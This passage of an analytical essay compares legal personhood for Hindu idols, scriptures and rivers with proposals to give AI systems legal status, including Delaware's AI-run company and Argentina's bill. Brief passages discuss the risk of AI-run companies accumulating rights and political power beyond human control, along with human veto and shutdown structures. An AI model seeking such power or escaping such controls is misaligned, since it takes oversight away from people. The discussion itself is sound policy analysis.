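Kurki answers that "corporation" can mean either an organised group of people or the bundle of rights and duties that exists under the company's name. He calls the bundle a legal platform and keeps the term "legal person" for whoever holds it. On this view, a man who sets up a company with himself as its only member gets a second platform without creating a new person. He can sell the second platform but not the first.

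The two meanings support different conclusions. If a company is an organised group, the example shows that groups of human beings can be legal persons, which isn't very surprising, since such groups can have aims and interests of their own. If a company is only a platform, the example shows that the law can create and name bundles of rights and duties, but not that a river, an idol or an AI system can hold one.

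### Who holds the idol's rights?

Kurki doesn't work through the case of the idol in detail, but his distinction fits it well. He describes an infant who owns property. A guardian manages the platform held in the infant's name, and the infant is supposed to benefit. With an idol, the platform consists of the endowed land and the rights and duties that go with it, and the shebait is the manager. It is less obvious who, like the infant, is supposed to benefit.

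Kurki sees three possibilities when a law declares a river to be a person. The law may benefit the river itself, it may benefit a group whose shared interests the managers represent, or it may have no beneficiary, with the managers only carrying out a purpose. Indian law has never fully settled which of these is true of idols, though Ayyar favoured the view that the worshippers are the beneficiaries, and Ramaswami the view that the managers carry out the donor's purpose.

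This weakens the first step of the argument about AI. If Ayyar or Ramaswami was right, Indian courts created a way of managing property for the benefit of worshippers, or for a donor's purpose, and put it in the idol's name. They did not show that a thing without a mind can hold rights. A legislature could create a similar arrangement in the name of an AI system, but it could also do so in the name of any other object.

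The legal theorist Raimo Siltala defends the more generous view. He accepts that idols and holy scriptures, such as the Quran, the Bible and the Torah, cannot speak for themselves. But he sees no objection to appointing a priest or another spokesman to express their supposed will, and would allow the same for a river or a rock. Kurki finds this implausible. If the priests believe that the rock has a will, it makes sense for them to treat it as a legal person, but someone who doesn't share the belief can describe the arrangement differently.

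Still, Siltala has a point about how courts work. Misra upheld the scripture's claim to its land without asking whether Sikhs were right about their Guru.

### Where AI fits

Kurki holds what he calls the some-limits view, that legal persons can mainly be sentient beings and organised groups, with AI systems as a possible third kind. He does not accept the stricter view that only human beings, or only persons in some philosophical sense, can be legal persons.

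To decide whether something is a legal person, Kurki asks whether it can hold rights and so be wronged, use legal powers such as making a contract, or be responsible for what it does. An infant can only be wronged, but that is enough to make it what he calls a passive legal person. A river meets none of these conditions. It has no intentions, so it can't agree to anything or be at fault for a flood. Kurki also thinks it can't be wronged, because only a being with experiences, to which it matters how others treat it, can be wronged.

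An AI system has a better chance than a river of being a legal person. One that negotiates and trades might be able to use legal powers, whether or not it feels anything. Kurki also argues that punishing an AI system could make sense, because the prospect of a penalty could deter it even if it doesn't deserve punishment in the way a human criminal does. But he says that treating something as a legal person presupposes that things can go well or badly for it. It is hard to say whether that is true of any AI system, and he leaves the matter open.

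He also thinks the answer need not be all or nothing. A legal system could give an AI system a platform that is only partly separate from its owner's and that the owner can take back. It could also let a human cancel the AI's contracts, or hold the AI responsible for some harms and its programmers for others.

If Kurki is right, an AI system might really be able to be a legal person, while an idol could not, at least for anyone who doesn't believe that a god is present in it. The AI system would qualify because of abilities that the idol lacks, so the idol cases wouldn't support the argument for AI personhood.

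### What the disagreement is about

Defenders of the view that anything can be a legal person can answer the example of the sip of coffee without conceding much. The sip is a problem because nobody has said what its rights would be or how anyone could respect them, whereas courts have worked out both for idols.

Tomasz Pietrzykowski, another legal theorist, holds a version of the view that already allows for this. As Kurki reports it, anything can be a legal person as long as binding legal rules let other people treat it as the holder of separate rights or duties. An idol easily meets this condition, while the sip of coffee seems not to. An AI system with its own bank account and an appointed representative would meet it.

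The two sides disagree mostly about what "legal person" means. For Pietrzykowski, it describes a position in a set of legal rules, and anything the rules can sensibly refer to may occupy it. Kurki thinks the occupant must also be the sort of thing that can have rights or act. He accepts that the laws about rivers are valid and have real consequences, and that calling a river a person may be worthwhile for symbolic reasons, but he thinks the river's personhood is a legal fiction.

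So he would accept that a court could let an AI system own property or sue in its own name. He and Gunkel agree on that practical question, and the argument from idols is enough to support it, because the law has done this for things without minds for a very long time. But if a court declared that the AI system owned the money in an account, we still would not know who benefits from it. It might be the system itself, the people who use it, or the company that runs it and appoints its representatives, as the rulers did for the Great Spaghetti Monster.

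## Would the legal status of an idol or a scripture suit an AI system?

If a legislature gave an AI system the status that Indian law gives a Hindu idol, the system could own property, sue and pay tax through a human manager, who would have to use the property for a fixed purpose. This status would suit an AI system badly in most respects, though in one or two it might be safer than what lawmakers are proposing.

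### An owner that can act

An idol acts only through its shebait, or human manager, whereas AI agents can already do much of a manager's work themselves. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop opened as an experiment in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this difference in a speech at Davos on 22 January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that AIs are obviously not persons in the ordinary sense, but that the law also recognises corporations, rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India as persons. He said this recognition had until now been "just legal fiction", because human trustees decide whether a Hindu god sues someone. AI systems can make decisions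 themselves, and Harari expects that they will soon be able to run a bank account, a lawsuit or a whole corporation without human executives.

In *Should robots be given a 'quasi-person' status?*, an excerpt in ThePrint from their book *AI on Trial*, Kumar and Alam (2025) compare AI systems with companies, unborn children, the dead and idols. They find that human beings administer all the others, while a highly autonomous AI system is "independent of any human agency". They also discuss Peter Asaro's 2007 proposal to treat robots as "quasi-persons". As they describe it, the law would protect an AI system from misuse, as it protects a child, but would not let it sign contracts. This status would withhold one of the few legal powers an AI agent could use without help.

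An AI system's ability to trade and sign contracts, which an idol lacks, doesn't make it a better candidate for the idol's legal position. The law of idols separates the owner from the manager, called the shebait, and doesn't require the owner to be able to do anything. Those abilities are qualifications for the shebait's job, and being capable gives a shebait no greater claim to the idol's land.

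A proposal in Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, divides the roles in roughly this way. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The AIC would be the legal person, able to own property, sue and take on debts. An AI agent would manage its daily affairs, and a single "member" would own the company.

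Unlike an AI agent, a shebait is a person, so a court can remove him and hold him to account if he sells the idol's house too cheaply. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, illustrate a related problem with a grandfather who has an art-supply business. He is distinct from his company, but he can control it because he is already a person. An AI system that the law treats as an object has no right to control anything, including a company set up in its name. A statute could give an AI agent the power to manage, but somebody else would still have to answer for how it used that power.

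### Whose property is it really?

Jaivir Singh argues that an idol's rights are really those of the community behind it, which raises the question of who would be behind an AI system. Alexander and colleagues point out that a river's custodians often have a long cultural relationship with it, which helps settle their rights and duties. A new technology has no such tradition.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires the member behind an AIC in the test programme to be an entity such as a company or a trust, not an individual. The nearest thing to a congregation would therefore be another company. The state would also gain. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to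 the state.

A donor could endow an AI system that gives free legal advice, on the same terms as a gift to an idol, so that the developer could never take the money for itself. Misra's concern about dishonest managers would apply here too. But an ordinary charitable trust could protect the money just as well, without putting anything in the AI system's name.

The idol cases are least helpful if the property is supposed to benefit the AI system itself. Alexander and colleagues suggest that deals with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might be more dependable if it could hold assets in its own name. They describe a pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tried offering Claude incentives and gave money to a charity of its "choosing". Such deals are meant to influence what the system does by offering it something it wants, whereas nobody endows an idol to change its behaviour.

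### Holding land and answering for harm

Indian courts have given idols rights so that they can own property and defend it. People who want legal personhood for AI often want AI systems to be liable for harm instead. Chesterman objected that companies would shift their risks onto a legal person that owned nothing.

In an example from *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the maker of a self-driving car argues that the car itself should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality". Kumar and Alam report that critics call such a legal person a "legal black hole", which absorbs the liability of the people behind it. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system the way punishment deters a human. Kurki is more hopeful about deterrence, but neither Brakel nor Kurki has much evidence.

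One reply is that a legislature does not have to copy the idol's status exactly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and reassemble to solve particular problems. A state could let an AI company own property and also require it to set money aside for anyone it harms.

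Delaware's proposal does something like this. The member loses its protection from the AIC's debts if it fails to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, or if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The capital requirement would provide some money for victims, but it is hard to say how much is adequate when nobody knows what the agent might do. When Spotlight Delaware asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, whether an AI company could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do that in the real world.

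The two kinds of legal person would protect different people even if enough money were set aside. At Bilaspur, the scripture's ownership kept the land from the family that managed it. An AIC's separate existence would protect its owner from people with claims against the company. Companies have long given their owners this protection, and it may be justified, but the scripture case does not support it.

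### Which copy is the person?

Misra's rule that only publicly installed copies of the scripture are juristic persons might seem useful for AI, because a popular model runs in many copies at once. Nobody seems to have applied the rule to AI, so doing so is speculative. The file containing a trained model would perhaps be like a copy of the scripture still at the printer's, which is not a juristic person. A legal person would exist only once somebody had publicly set up a particular running system, with a name, a job and some property, in a way that outsiders could verify.

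This would at least prevent a developer from creating a million legal persons by copying a file. But a scripture stays in a room, and its text doesn't change. Alexander and colleagues note that even a single running copy of an AI model may use servers in several cities or countries. Developers also keep updating their models, and it is unclear whether an updated model is the same individual with new knowledge or a different one.

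Misra did not need to say whether the installed copies were one person or many, because they do nothing, whereas copies of an AI system can all act at once. Brakel contrasts a river, which is singular, with a system that could become millions of near-identical versions overnight, all with much the same interests. He worries about the effect on the principle of one person, one vote. An idol's legal status includes the right to sue but not to vote, and the right to sue could also cause trouble if a thousand copies each filed a lawsuit.

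The simplest solution is to make a company, rather than the model, the legal person. Alexander and colleagues count this as an advantage of juristic personhood, since lawyers can draft a company's founding documents without first working out where one AI individual ends and another begins. The company would remain the same person when its software changed. Ramaswami's view of idols has a similar advantage, because it ties the person to the donor's purpose rather than to the stone. Official registration would make the company a legal person, as public installation does for a scripture.

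### Why the fiction works for a river

Alexander and colleagues still think that a juristic person of this kind would be wrong for the AI systems that might most need legal status. They distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons that it merely recognises, such as human beings. The law can dissolve a company or take away its rights, but it may not take away a human being's basic rights. They group rivers and idols with companies. They argue that when a legislature makes a river a person, it really creates an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object.

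Legal personhood works for a river because the river doesn't need to be an actual person. Nobody wants a river to marry, make business decisions or be freed from bondage, and a river can't ask for these things. People might want all of them for future humanlike robots, and the robots might ask for them too. Setting up a company in a robot's name wouldn't help, because the robot would still be an object and the state could dissolve the company.

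The paper concludes that today's chatbots should remain objects in law. For some hypothetical later systems, it tentatively favours the kind of recognition that human beings have, perhaps with an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. Its argument is based on the need to keep the law consistent and does not assume that the systems would be conscious.

The argument is more convincing for rivers than for idols. Alexander and colleagues cite the 1925 Privy Council case about an idol's will as an example of caretakers acting for an object. So legal personhood can work even when followers sincerely believe that the juristic person is someone. However, an AI system might tell a court that its caretaker was misrepresenting it, and no shebait (an idol's caretaker) has ever faced that objection from the idol.

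### Rights by way of a company

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both kinds of legal personhood for AI. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, where Brakel also works. They argue that nothing deserves human-like rights without a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to support personhood, partly because they run as many copies at once.

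Hoel and Aguirre object to juristic personhood because of the power it could give AI systems. Hoel argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that companies have accumulated many of the rights of persons over the centuries, and that an AI system running a company would inherit them all. American companies can spend money to influence elections, for example, so AI systems running them could too. Such systems could also argue for more rights, and people would sympathise with them more easily than with a company. Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any rights for AI would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that leaves humans powerless.

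"Inherit" is too strong, because a manager uses a company's rights without owning them. But this distinction is not very reassuring if no human tells the manager what to do.

Legal persons do not all have the same rights. The US Supreme Court has held that companies have freedom of speech and that privately held ones can exercise a religion. Indian idols have far fewer rights, as Justice Chandrachud's opinion in the Sabarimala case illustrates. An idol would therefore be a safer model than an American company for a state that wanted AI systems to hold property and do little else.

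*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers some reassurance that governments can dissolve the companies they create, including any that AI systems run. This is a good legal answer, but Hoel and Aguirre could reply that a rich company might have spent years lobbying by the time anyone wanted to dissolve it.

Karsten Brensing, who has worked on legal personhood for animals since 2015 and now also works on AI, proposes a structure with more control. An operating company would own assets and make contracts independently, while a holding company above it would have a veto and the power to shut it down. If either company violated their agreement, the operating company would cease to function. Brensing compares this structure with the office that acts for the Whanganui River, and thinks the Uttarakhand ruling failed because it included nothing similar.

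Having humans run the holding company would partly answer Harari, because they could always overrule the AI system. But their veto is only useful if they understand what the operating company is doing and are willing to stop it, and they may be reluctant if they also take its profits. Brensing also intends the structure for systems that have developed interests of their own, and shutting down such a system is less clearly equivalent to dissolving a company.

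### Bans and bills

No AI system has yet become a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho passed its ban in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and both laws also rule out personhood for animals, natural features and inanimate objects, which seems to cover rivers and idols. The bans are probably popular. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. But these bans don't obviously stop an AI system from managing a company.

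Argentine President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a new category of company for businesses run by AI, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports. Harari warned against the plan, and the two were arguing about it in June, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026).

Milei calls these businesses "non-human corporations", but Stanciuc points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' fears that it would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity. Unlimited liability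 should make impunity less likely, unless the promoter has no money. On liability, the Argentine bill is stricter than Delaware's, which would shield the owner.

The Delaware bill would allow AICs only within a thirty-month test programme. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide which companies could take part. Each applicant would have to swear that it could terminate its AI agent. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Quinn notes that the bill would also exempt many of the programme's records from the state's freedom of information law.

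James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.
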